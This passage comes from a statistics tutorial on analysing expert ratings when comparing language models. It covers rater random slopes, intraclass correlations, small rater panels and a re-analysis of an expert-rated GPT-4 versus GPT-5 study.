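rater slope / nᵣ + item slope / nᵢ + 2 × residual / (nᵢ nᵣ)

which comes to 0.3125 again.

The meaning of the coefficient and variances depends on how c is coded. Judd and colleagues use 1 and −1, so their coefficient is half the gap and their slope variances are a quarter of the ones here. With 1 for GPT-5 and 0 for GPT-4, the coefficient is still the gap, but the intercept variance measures how much raters differ in severity towards GPT-4 only.

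Maximum likelihood finds the values that would have made the observed ratings most probable. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) also corrects for the analyst having estimated the gap from the same ratings. Without this correction the variance estimates are too small, much as they are when a sum of squares is divided by n instead of n − 1. In a complete table, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, as long as none of them is negative. Kishore compared the two methods on simulated ratings, and the estimates matched to three decimals.

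Judd and colleagues warn against fitting crossed data as if each rater had a separate set of items, a mistake they have seen in print. The model then has no term for an item that all the raters found easier for GPT-5. For the example table, this mistake gives a standard error of 0.43, the same as treating the items as fixed, instead of 0.56.

### What a random intercept for raters leaves out

Many papers report fitting a mixed model "to account for raters" when the model contains only a random intercept for each rater. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people annotate offensive text, explains that an intercept is an annotator's starting point. One person may be very sensitive to hateful language and another much less so. A random slope would let the effect of another variable, such as which AI model wrote the text, differ between annotators.

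In a crossed comparison, each rater's starting point cancels out of the gap. A statistical model with a rater intercept but no rater slope therefore adjusts for something that doesn't affect the gap and leaves out the raters' differing preferences, which do affect it.

A model of the example table with intercepts for raters, items and rater-item pairs but no slopes gives a standard error of 0.28, the same as if the twelve differences were independent. If the model has intercepts only for raters, the differences in difficulty between items also go into the residual. That can accidentally raise the standard error, perhaps past the correct value.

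The error gets worse as more items are added. If the same three raters scored 400 items, the intercept-only model would give a standard error of about 0.03, while the correct figure would be 0.42 because the study would still average only three raters' preferences.

Leaving out the slopes is common. *ScholarEval* (2025) compares a system for evaluating research ideas with "deep research" tools. Each expert judged several ideas, and the mixed model has one random effect per participant to account for experts who rate consistently higher or lower than others. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised language models, collected 16 ratings from each participant, covering four models in four domains, and also gave participants only an intercept. The twenty-expert comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 re-analysed in a later section has this structure too.

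The effect of leaving out the participant slope depends on how much people differ in their preferences between AI models. For two of the four AI models in a design like that of *PRISM-X*, if the preference for one over the other varies between people as much as the leftover noise in a single difference, the correct variance of the gap is about 2.5 times the one from the intercept-only model. If nearly everyone has the same preference, the two variances are almost equal. An analyst can estimate how much preferences vary by fitting the slope.

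A model with many random effects may fail to converge, especially with few raters, so leaving out a slope can be reasonable. The notes *choosing random effects terms in mixed models* suggest that it may make sense to drop terms whose variance is very small or which are of less interest. Neither criterion fits the rater slope well in this kind of study, because it is the term of most interest, and with a small panel an estimate near zero is weak evidence that the variance is small.

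### Missing ratings

Suppose B never scored item 4. The mean of the other eleven differences is 0.91, up from 0.75 with all twelve, because the rater who likes GPT-5 least skipped the item on which it did worst. An additive fit uses what the other eleven differences show about B and item 4 to predict −0.5 for the empty cell, which brings the gap back down to 0.79. A mixed model makes a similar adjustment, but pulls extreme raters and items somewhat towards the average. It can also use rows in which a rater scored only one model's answer, which would be useless in a table of differences.

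A few ratings missing at random have little effect on the estimates. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. Often many more ratings are missing by design, because experts don't have time to read everything. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, simulated 48,000 data sets in which two or three raters from a pool of three, five or ten scored each subject, so that up to 80% of the possible ratings were missing. Mean squares are not straightforward to calculate from such data, but maximum likelihood with random effects for subjects and raters estimated the variance components accurately on average, and performed better overall than a Bayesian model or a factor model.

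In those simulations, the missing ratings were chosen at random. If a rater skips GPT-4's worst answers because they are too incoherent to score, the table loses ratings that would have widened the gap, and no estimation method can recover them from the scores alone. Researchers should therefore decide which items each rater scores, and have the rater score both models' answers to each one.

### Zero estimates and small panels

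The estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a variance can't be. If the rater mean square in the example had been 0.10 instead of 2.25, the rater component would have been (0.10 − 0.139) / 4, or about −0.01. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero. lme4 doesn't allow estimates below zero, and it gives a "singular fit" warning when an estimate is zero.

An estimate of zero is often due to chance, so it doesn't show that the raters agreed about the gap. Suppose the true rater component were 0.05 and everything else were as in the example. With three raters and four items, about 32% of studies would produce an estimate of zero or below. Those studies would show no model-by-rater interaction, although the choice of raters would typically move the gap by 0.13 points.

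Testing whether the component is zero isn't conclusive either. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the usual likelihood-ratio test is easy to misuse here, because zero is at the edge of the possible values. For a single variance, the ordinary chi-square table gives a p-value twice as large as it should be, so an analyst who uses it will drop terms too readily.

Positive estimates from small panels are also imprecise. The table shows how far the true variance could plausibly be from the estimate if the raters' average gaps follow a normal distribution and residual noise is negligible.

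| Raters | Lower end of the 95% interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.36 × estimate | 8.3 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.58 × estimate | 2.1 × estimate |

Thousands of ratings don't give a precise estimate of the severity variance if they come from only three raters. Kishore's 7,200 ratings gave a residual variance of 0.108, with an interval from 0.104 to 0.112, but the severity variance for the three language models that served as raters was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. In a comparison of two models, the variance of the rater slope is also hard to estimate from few raters, because each rater provides only one average gap.

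Advice on the minimum number of raters is fairly consistent. *Decomposing the True Score Variance in Rated Responses to Divergent Thinking-Tasks*, a study of creativity ratings, had much more trouble estimating the rater variance for a criterion with three raters than for one with four, and recommends at least four, if not five. *Comparing Hyperprior Distributions to Estimate Variance Components for Interrater Reliability Coefficients* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2020) recommends at least three, and no method in its simulations gave unbiased results with two. These are minimums for getting a usable estimate at all, and the table suggests that even five raters leave a lot of doubt about the size of the variance.

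The analyst can express that doubt with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many artificial data sets to see how much the answers vary. When resampling the table, the analyst has to draw whole raters and whole items, because drawing single ratings at random would break up the pattern of who scored what. This works badly with three raters. One draw in nine consists of the same rater three times, and for the example table the method would put the raters' error variance at 0.125 instead of 0.1875. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new raters from the fitted model, avoids this particular fault but depends on the fitted variance being about right.

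A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the variance are before the ratings are seen. The result is a distribution of plausible variances, and the interval for the gap takes the whole distribution into account. With three raters, the prior has a lot of influence. A uniform prior gives too much weight to implausibly large variances. In 2020 simulations, ten Hove and colleagues found that a half-t prior, which gives more weight to values near zero, did slightly better, though the number of raters mattered more than the choice of prior. They also found that the mean of the resulting distribution greatly overstated the variation between raters, while its peak was accurate with three or more raters.

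Researchers planning a study can sometimes use more raters without paying for more ratings, by giving each rater fewer answers. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Interrater reliability for multilevel data*, found that most of the estimation problems shrank when each subject's raters came from a larger pool. Ten experts who each read a third of the answers provide more information about how experts differ than three who read all of them.

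### What one output per item can't show

The item component of 0.50 includes both lasting differences between items and chance variation in single outputs. If GPT-5 happened to produce an unusually good text for item 3, all three raters read that same text and scored it higher, so the effect was counted in the item component instead of the residual.

This doesn't matter for a claim about new items, because a new item would bring both a new interaction and a new output. It matters when the items are fixed, because the standard error of 0.43 in the earlier table assumes that the outputs are fixed too. If a hospital will always use these four questions but get new answers each time, the standard error is between 0.43 (if the whole 0.50 is a lasting difference between the items) and 0.56 (if it is all chance variation in the answers).

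To separate output luck from lasting differences between items, researchers have to ask each model the same question more than once. Suppose they ask twice, and the panel's mean difference on item 1 is 1.4 for the first pair of answers and 0.6 for the second. The variance of these two differences is 0.32, of which about 0.05 is residual noise from the three raters. If the other items gave similar results, output luck would account for about 0.27 of the 0.50, leaving 0.23 for lasting differences between items. In lme4, the analyst gives every generated text its own label, adds (1 | output), and changes the last term of the model to (c | rater:item).

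That changed term separates the three-way interaction between model, rater and item from the residual, which is impossible with one output per item. *DEPART* (2026) analyses the scores of 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, and it faces the same limit because it has only one score for each combination. It leaves the three-way interaction out of its model because including it "would simply re-label noise". Even with several outputs per item, the residual still mixes a rater's reaction to one particular text with the rater's inconsistency. These can be separated only by having raters mark the same text twice without telling them it is a repeat.

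Ordinary mixed models also assume that the residual variance is the same everywhere. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, relax this assumption by adding a second equation that lets the residual variance differ between persons and between items. If raters are only more erratic about GPT-4's answers than about GPT-5's, a complete table of differences doesn't need this equation, because the variance of each difference includes both models' residual variances. Unequal noise between items is a better reason to add the equation, but a study with four items would have too few to estimate it.

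### Several criteria from one rater

Expert raters often score each answer on several criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. This multiplies the number of scores without adding raters or items. As an extreme case, suppose the three raters had used five criteria and given the same differences on all of them. The table would have 60 differences instead of twelve. An analyst who treated all 60 as independent would get a standard error of 0.12 and put the gap more than six standard errors from zero. The correct standard error would still be 0.56, because the extra columns repeat the same differences.

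When one rater scores one text on several criteria, the scores tend to move together, even though real criteria aren't copies of each other. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), human raters gave each essay an overall score before scoring it on task completion, delivery and language use. A rater who has just judged an essay good may well be generous on all three. Even when raters judge each criterion separately, an expert who likes GPT-5's style may reward it under both clarity and completeness.

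The simplest solution is to average each rater's scores for an output across the criteria, then subtract one model's average from the other's. This restores a table with one difference per item and rater, and the averaging removes some of the residual noise. An analyst interested in the separate criteria can repeat the calculation for each one, but shouldn't count agreement between the results as independent confirmation.

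*Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, shows how to include the scoring criteria in the model. Two raters each scored 419 school texts on the same eight scales, from audience awareness to punctuation, giving 6,704 ratings. An analyst can treat the scales as a random facet if other scales would have served as well, or as a fixed facet if the claim is only about these eight aspects of writing. For fixed scales, the tutorial also fits a multivariate model, which estimates separate variance components for each scale and the covariances between scales.

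The covariances determine how much adding a criterion reduces the rater variance. Suppose the rater component of the gap is 0.528 for accuracy and 0.528 for clarity. If raters' preferences on the two were uncorrelated, the component for their average would be half that, 0.264. With a covariance of 0.45, it is (0.528 + 0.528 + 2 × 0.45) / 4 = 0.489, so the second criterion removes only about 7% of the rater variance.

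## What an intraclass correlation says about a model gap

Papers that compare AI models rarely print the full table of ratings or the variance components. Many report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead, including some of the GPT-5 studies re-analysed later. An ICC is the share of the variance in ratings that lies between the rated objects, here usually the models' outputs. If the ICC is 0.8, 80% of the variance comes from differences between outputs that the raters agree on, and the other 20% comes from the raters and from noise. A gap between two models can be unreliable even when the ICC is high, and reliable even when the ICC is close to zero.

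### Six results from one set of scores

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six ICC formulas to one dataset, in which four judges scored six targets. Some judges were much harsher than others, and the judges' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 7.67, according to the copy of the data in AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation*. The mean squares give variance components of 2.555 between targets, 5.245 for judge severity and 1.020 for the residual.

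| Form | One judge | Mean of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Two-way, consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In a two-way design, the same raters score every object, so the analyst can separate the raters' severity from the residual. If each object has its own raters, as in a one-way design, a low score could mean a poor object or a harsh panel.

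Absolute agreement counts severity as error and consistency does not:

agreement = between objects / (between objects + severity + residual)

consistency = between objects / (between objects + residual)

For the four judges, the agreement ICC is 2.555 / 8.820 = 0.29 and the consistency ICC is 2.555 / 3.575 = 0.71. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC as a sign that raters differ systematically, as these judges clearly do. The formulas for the mean of k raters give higher ICCs because they divide the severity and residual variances by k.

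Shrout and Fleiss call the agreement form ICC(2,1) for one rater and ICC(2,k) for the mean of k. Their consistency forms are ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k), which they reserve for fixed raters. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) separated the choice between agreement and consistency from the choice between random and fixed raters, which brought the number of forms to ten. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) notes that the formulas are the same for random and fixed raters, and only the interpretation changes.

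Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, connect these forms to generalisability theory. If raters are random and are the only source of error, the consistency ICC is the generalisability coefficient, which uses relative error, and the agreement ICC is the dependability index, which uses absolute error. They also argue that raters should seldom, if ever, count as fixed in a reliability study, since even the judges of the US Supreme Court change over time.

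The consistency ICC has faults that make it nearly useless for judging a gap between two models. It still looks like the better choice of ICC for a crossed comparison, because rater severity cancels, and Shrout and Fleiss recommend it for comparing groups within each judge.

### What an ICC for one model leaves out

Suppose a paper reports an ICC for GPT-5's outputs and another for GPT-4's. Within GPT-5's ratings the model never changes, so the parts of a rating from the earlier equation combine into three variances:

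- between outputs: item + model-by-item + output
- between raters: severity + model-by-rater
- residual: item-by-rater + residual

An ICC computed from one model's scores has no separate term for the model-by-rater interaction. A rater who gives every GPT-5 answer an extra point for its style looks the same as a lenient rater unless that rater's GPT-4 scores are also examined. The consistency ICC excludes both leniency and a preference for GPT-5, and the agreement ICC combines them, although only the preference affects the gap.

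Differences in item difficulty raise the ICC but cancel out of the gap. Model-by-item variance and output variance also raise the ICC, because the raters agree that some answers are better than others, but this variance makes the gap less certain. If GPT-5's quality varied more from one question to the next, the ICC of its ratings would rise and the gap would be harder to measure.

In the invented table below, three raters score four items from 1 to 10.

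| Rater | GPT-4, items 1 to 4 | GPT-5, items 1 to 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 |
| C | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1 |

The raters agree perfectly on which answers are better within each model, so the consistency ICC is 1 for both. The agreement ICC for a single rater is 0.95 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-5. Yet rater C prefers GPT-4. The mean gap is 0.67 points in GPT-5's favour, with a standard error of 0.88, so a different set of three raters could easily favour GPT-4.

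The next table has the opposite pattern.

| Rater | GPT-4, items 1 to 4 | GPT-5, items 1 to 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 6, 5 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 6 | 2 |
| C | 6, 5, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 7, 7 | 1.75 |

Here the raters don't agree at all on which of a model's answers are better, and rater A is about two points harsher than rater C. Every form of the two-way ICC is 0 for both models. But every rater puts GPT-5 about two points ahead. The mean gap is 1.92 with a standard error of 0.28, so it is nearly seven standard errors from zero.

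An ICC that pools both models' outputs has the same problem, because the model-by-rater interaction goes into the residual, where it is mixed with raters' reactions to particular items. In these two tables, the pooled consistency ICC is higher for the unstable gap (0.89) than for the stable one (0.79).

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) examines a similar puzzle in well-known psychology tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. A large replication project found this effect in every attempt. However, the task is often poor at telling people apart, because most of them slow down by a similar amount. That similarity makes the average effect easy to detect but keeps the ICC low.

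Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that reliability depends on the ratio of true differences to measurement error, while a test of a mean depends on their sum. You can't work out the sum from the ratio alone. For example, an ICC of 0.8 could come from a true variance of 0.4 and an error variance of 0.1, or from variances of 4 and 1. An average over the same number of outputs would be much less precise with the second pair.

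### Low ICCs in the connective tissue study

A reader who knows the ICC for one rater can calculate it for the mean of k raters with the Spearman-Brown formula:

ICC for k raters = k × ICC for one / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC for one]

The ICC was very low in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026). German patient organisations supplied 80 questions, 20 each about lupus, myositis, Sjögren disease and systemic sclerosis. The researchers put each question once to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Search, whose AI Overview they recorded. Five rheumatologists, who didn't know which system wrote each answer, ranked the four answers to each question and scored them from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate) for correctness, empathy and comprehensibility. The raters had no training for the task,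 and the study did not include GPT-4.

The agreement ICC was 0.109 for one physician, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.129. For five physicians, the formula gives 5 × 0.109 / (1 + 4 × 0.109) = 0.545 / 1.436, or about 0.38, close to the 0.379 that Kremer and colleagues reported. Even the mean rating from five specialists was a poor predictor of how other specialists would score a particular answer.

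Nonetheless, the physicians had clear preferences between systems. They ranked Gemini first 63% of the time and last 6% of the time, and Google first 3% of the time and last 57%. The systems differed significantly in empathy, comprehensibility and overall rating. Most of the significant pairwise differences were between Gemini and another system, usually Google, and some in systemic sclerosis involved Claude. Google gave no answer to 8 of the 80 questions, and the researchers automatically ranked missing answers last, which accounts for about 10 of its 57 percentage points.

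The low ICC and the clear preferences are compatible because they concern different averages. The ICC for five physicians describes the mean of five ratings. When the systems are compared on one disease, each system's mean covers up to 100 ratings, from five physicians on 20 questions, so independent noise largely averages out. But averaging over questions doesn't remove a physician's liking for Gemini's style, and there were only five physicians.

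The study therefore shows that systems can really differ even when the ICC is low, but it provides weaker evidence that other rheumatologists would agree. Kremer and colleagues don't specify whether their tests treated each rating as a separate observation. If they did, the p-values don't account for each physician's lasting preferences, the same mistake made by the analyst who treated twelve differences as independent. They also don't specify whether they calculated the ICC across questions or answers, or which scores they used. The patients' ratings provide some reassurance, because the twenty patients, five for each disease, rated the answers separately and also ranked Gemini first most often (59%) and Google last most often (55%).

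Researchers can also use the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to find how many raters they would need for a given ICC. Raising the ICC from 0.109 to 0.75 would take 25 physicians. Shrout and Fleiss recommend starting from the lower end of the interval, which gives 30. But that many raters are needed to score individual answers dependably, and measuring a gap could take far fewer or far more.

When a paper reports only the ICC for the mean rating, the formula can also be used to calculate the ICC for a single rater. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated people's warmth, and the mean rating had a reliability of 0.90. The researcher then drew conclusions about individual observers, but the formula gives a reliability of only 0.23 for one observer's ratings.

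### When all the answers are good

An ICC can fall without the raters becoming less precise. Suppose GPT-4's answers range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 1.0 between outputs, and the raters' error variance is 0.25, which means a typical error of 0.5 points. The consistency ICC for one rater is 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.80. Now suppose GPT-5's answers are nearly all good, so the variance between outputs is only 0.05, and the same raters make errors of the same size. The ICC drops to 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17.

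Statisticians call this range restriction. It is especially likely to affect comparisons of a new model with an old one, because improvements often remove the worst answers. A reader who saw 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for GPT-5 might conclude that the experts had lost their ability to judge, when they simply had less to distinguish. Koo and Li mention this explanation for low ICCs, along with small numbers of subjects or raters. It may apply to the connective tissue study too, where the physicians' average scores for correctness were between 1.23 and 1.98 for every system and disease. (A rating scale that runs out of room at the top can also hide a real gap, which a later section covers.)

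Including some terrible answers raises the ICC because they are easy to recognise. Stanford AIMS Lab warns of a similar problem with benchmarks, where a test can have high overall reliability but still be unable to tell the best models apart.

Gilardi, Ballabio and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of medical educational background on the diagnostic quality of ChatGPT‐4 responses*, found that the ICC differed greatly between criteria. Three experts scored ChatGPT-4's answers to 15 people who had each presented the same five difficult cases. The ICC was 0.98 for the position of the correct diagnosis in the model's list, 0.39 for clarity and 0.15 for the use of medical terminology.

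Finding a diagnosis in a list takes little judgement, and the correct one was sometimes near the top and sometimes missing, so a high ICC is unsurprising. The low ICC for terminology may mean that the experts had different standards, or that ChatGPT-4 used medical terms well almost every time. Gilardi and colleagues chose the diagnosis score for their main comparison because of its ICC. That seems reasonable for such a clear-cut outcome, but as a general rule it could lead researchers to drop a criterion just because most answers were good.

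### Agreement measured with AC2

Some researchers respond to a low ICC by reporting AC2, a coefficient developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. AC2 measures how close the raters' scores are, with partial credit for near misses, after a correction for the agreement expected by chance:

AC2 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It doesn't compare the raters' errors with the differences between outputs, so it can stay high when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5. That makes it a sensible way to show that raters used the scale similarly, but it can't show that they can tell a better answer from a worse one, or which model they prefer.

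Suppose two raters score 100 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Rater A gives GPT-5 all 5s, and gives GPT-4 ninety 5s and ten 4s. Rater B gives the same scores with the models swapped. For each model, the raters match on 90 answers and differ by one point on ten. If a one-point difference counts as three quarters of full agreement, observed agreement is 0.975. Chance agreement under Gwet's formula is 0.071, so AC2 is (0.975 − 0.071) / (1 − 0.071), or 0.97, for both models.

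The consistency ICC is 0 for both models, and the raters disagree about which model is better. Rater A favours GPT-5 by 0.1, and rater B favours GPT-4 by 0.1.

An AC2 of 0.97 is somewhat useful here, because raters whose scores are this close can't differ by much in the gaps they find. If the study had found a gap of two points, close agreement on both models would be reassuring. But AC2 measures closeness relative to the length of the scale, and two good models may be only a tenth of a point apart, so a reader needs to compare the raters' differences with the size of the gap.

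### "Good", "excellent" and what to report instead

Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Researchers cite these labels widely, though Koo and Li also say there are "no standard values" for acceptable reliability. They advise applying the labels to the confidence interval, so an ICC of 0.93 with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97 is "good to excellent".

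Other papers use different scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* attributes to Koo and Li a scale on which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or above is excellent. In *A systematic review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer*, 0.61 to 0.80 is "considerable". An ICC of 0.70 is therefore moderate, good or considerable, depending on the paper. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis* also states that the field has no known standard of acceptability.

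Adopting a common scale would not help much. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on how people will use the measurement. A hospital that wants one doctor to approve or reject individual answers needs a high single-rater ICC for agreement. Researchers who want to know which of two models is better on average might manage with an ICC near zero. On Koo and Li's scale, reliability is good or excellent in the invented table with the unstable gap but poor in the one with the stable gap.

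Papers often leave out the details that would let a reader interpret the figure, a complaint made in *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017). To be usable, an ICC needs:

- its form: one-way or two-way, consistency or agreement, and one rater or the mean of several
- the number of raters, and whether they all scored the same outputs
- the rated objects: whether they were outputs or items, and whether they came from one model or both
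- a confidence interval

Readers need the number of raters to convert between the ICC for one rater and the ICC for the raters' mean. They also need to know whether all the raters scored the same outputs, because Ten Hove and colleagues show that rater severity partly re-enters the consistency ICC when some outputs had different raters from others.

Ten Hove and colleagues also ask researchers to publish all the variance components, so that others can calculate the figure they need. For a model comparison, these should come from an analysis of both models' ratings that includes the model-by-rater interaction. If that is impractical, a paper could list the gap that each rater found. A reader who saw gaps of 2, 1 and −1 in one paper and 2, 2 and 1.75 in another would know to trust the second result more, even without an ICC.

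## Re-analysing the twenty-expert comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Nine days after GPT-5's release, Georgios Georgiou, a linguist at the University of Nicosia, posted *Capabilities of GPT-5 across critical domains* (Georgiou, 2025), an expert-rated comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4. Georgiou recruited fourteen linguists and six clinicians who specialise in communication disorders and related areas. All twenty held academic roles and were familiar with ChatGPT.

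The linguists scored texts in four domains: lesson planning, marking an assignment, research writing and ethical reasoning. The clinicians scored only clinical diagnosis. Each domain had five or six criteria, such as accuracy or creativity, and raters scored how far a text met each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Georgiou told the raters that ChatGPT had written the texts but not which version, and randomised the order. Each rater scored both models' texts, so a rater's severity cancels out of the gap between the models.

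The comparison's weak point is its small number of texts. Georgiou describes one prompt per domain and apparently used one output from each model. The published results fit this: all 29 gaps are multiples of 1/14 in the linguists' domains and of 1/6 in the clinicians', as expected if each rater gave one whole-number score to one text per model. With two texts per model, about half of the linguists' gaps would probably have been odd multiples of 1/28.

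The table lists the gap on each criterion in the paper's order. The mean gaps are simple averages of these figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Domain | What the models had to write | Gap on each criterion | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan | A 75-minute master's class on theories of second language acquisition | 0.79, 1.00, 1.07, 0.71, 1.57, −0.86 | 0.71 |
| Assessment | An evaluation of an assignment on teaching English sounds to Greek speakers | −0.21, 0.07, 0.14, 0.64, 0.21 | 0.17 |
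| Clinical diagnosis | Diagnostic guidance on developmental language disorder | 1.17, 1.17, 1.50, 1.50, 1.17, 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Research | A 1,000-word introduction on how Cypriot Greek speakers perceive English vowels | 1.07, 0.79, 1.57, 0.79, 1.07, 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Ethics | An explanation of why people consider some languages more beautiful or logical | 0.93, 0.79, −0.07, 0.71, 0.86, 0.79 | 0.67 |

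Georgiou concludes that GPT-5 significantly outperformed GPT-4 in every domain except assessment. The older model may not have been the original GPT-4, because Georgiou calls it GPT-4o at one point in the clinical results.

### Headline figures that cover one criterion

For each domain, Georgiou reports one main coefficient as the difference between the models: 0.79 for lesson plans, −0.22 for assessment, 1.17 for clinical diagnosis, 1.07 for research and 0.93 for ethics. Apart from a rounding difference in assessment, these are the gaps on the first criterion in each row of the table. The 0.79 for lesson plans, for example, is the gap on alignment with learning objectives. The statistical model included an interaction between AI model and criterion, and with R's usual coding, the main coefficient in such a model is the gap on the first criterion only.

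This matters most for assessment, where the reported difference of −0.22 puts GPT-5 slightly behind but covers only the validity of the marking. Averaged over all five criteria, GPT-5 was 0.17 points ahead, mostly because raters thought its evaluation had more depth and breadth.

The lesson-plan results also contain a contradiction. The text says the models differed significantly on every criterion except the single criterion of clarity and practicality, but the results table shows GPT-4 ahead on it by 0.86 points, with a p-value below 0.01. Georgiou may have meant that this was the only criterion on which GPT-5 had no advantage, since the paper later describes GPT-4's plan as more accessible and GPT-5's as richer but more demanding. Either way, the linguists rated GPT-4's plan clearer and more practical, by a wider margin than GPT-5's lead on two of the other criteria.

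The mean gap is 0.71 when all six criteria have equal weight. Leaving out the clarity and practicality criterion would raise it to 1.03. A teacher who needs a plan for tomorrow morning might give that criterion more weight than the rest and prefer GPT-4's plan.

### Recovering the residual variance

Georgiou doesn't report variance components, but the standard errors contain one of them. Dividing an estimate by its t-value gives a more precise standard error than the rounded one in print. For example, GPT-5's lesson plan led by 1.57 points on creativity with a t-value of 8.03, so the standard error is 1.57 / 8.03 = 0.196.

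The gap on one criterion is the difference between two averages of fourteen scores. In a model with only a random intercept for each rater, its squared standard error is therefore twice the residual variance divided by 14. Solving for the residual variance gives

0.196² × 14 / 2 = 0.27

For clinical diagnosis, the standard error is 0.337 and there were six raters, so the residual variance is 0.337² × 6 / 2 = 0.34. The same steps give residual variances of 0.25 for assessment, 0.33 for research and 0.24 for ethics. A single score typically differed by about half a point from the score predicted from the rater's severity and the panel's average.

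This residual includes the model-by-rater interaction, raters' slips, and differences in how they judge particular criteria. Georgiou's statistical model has no random slope for raters, so it can't separate the interaction from the rest.

### How much the raters could matter

However, the residual variance limits how large the model-by-rater interaction can be. Each linguist gave twelve scores for the lesson plans, rating two texts on six criteria each. Subtracting the linguist's own average leaves eleven independent comparisons between those scores, and only one of them is the overall difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4. The residual variance averages the raters' disagreement over all eleven.

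In the worst case, all of that disagreement concerns the one comparison that matters, whose variance is then eleven times the average. The mean gap also averages over six criteria, which divides the variance by six. So the squared standard error of the mean gap can be at most 11/6 times the squared standard error for one criterion:

0.196² × 11 / 6 = 0.070

The square root is 0.26 points. If raters had no lasting preference for either model, averaging over the six criteria would instead reduce the standard error to 0.196 / √6 = 0.08, which is the figure Georgiou's statistical model implies.

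| Domain | Mean gap | Standard error if raters have no lasting preferences | Largest possible standard error from raters | Gap divided by largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2.7 |
| Assessment | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.1 |
| Research | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.5 |
| Ethics | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 2.7 |

With fourteen raters, a gap must be about 2.16 standard errors from zero to pass the usual test, and with six raters about 2.57. Four of the five gaps pass even in the worst case. The missing random slope is a flaw, but it can't have caused these results. If fourteen other linguists with similar backgrounds read the same two lesson plans, they would very probably also prefer GPT-5's on average.

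Rater error accounts for at most 28% to 38% of the gap in those four domains, and probably much less, because some of the residual surely comes from raters weighing the criteria differently. This limit assumes that every rater scored every criterion for both texts and that the fitted variance for rater severity was above zero. It also covers only disagreement between raters, so it excludes any preference for GPT-5's style that all fourteen shared.

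The result for assessment is less clear. With a standard error of 0.08, the gap of 0.17 is about two standard errors from zero and would be barely significant. With a standard error of 0.25, it would be far from significant. The published figures are compatible with either a small lead for GPT-5 in marking or no lead, so there is very little support for Georgiou's suggestion that progress in grading may have reached a plateau.

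With the raw ratings, an analyst could replace the worst case with an exact figure. Each rater's average gap in each domain would be enough, which is 62 numbers for the whole study. The Georgiou preprint doesn't include them. In August 2025, its online record had one version, no journal reference and no link to data. No journal version, public dataset or published reply seems to have followed.

### What "excellent" reliability means here

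Georgiou reports intraclass correlations (ICCs) from 0.86 to 0.96 and calls the agreement between raters excellent in all domains, but doesn't specify the form of the ICC or whether it describes one rater or the panel's average.

The reported coefficient is almost certainly for the average of the raters, not for a single rater. Suppose the rated objects were the twelve lesson-plan scores (two plans on six criteria). For a single rater to reach even 0.86, the variance between those scores would have to be about six times the residual variance, or roughly 1.6 (a standard deviation of 1.3 points). The gaps between the models supply less than a fifth of that variance. The rest would have to come from differences between criteria, with both plans scoring close to 5 on some and close to 2 on others. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of both plans as broadly competent.

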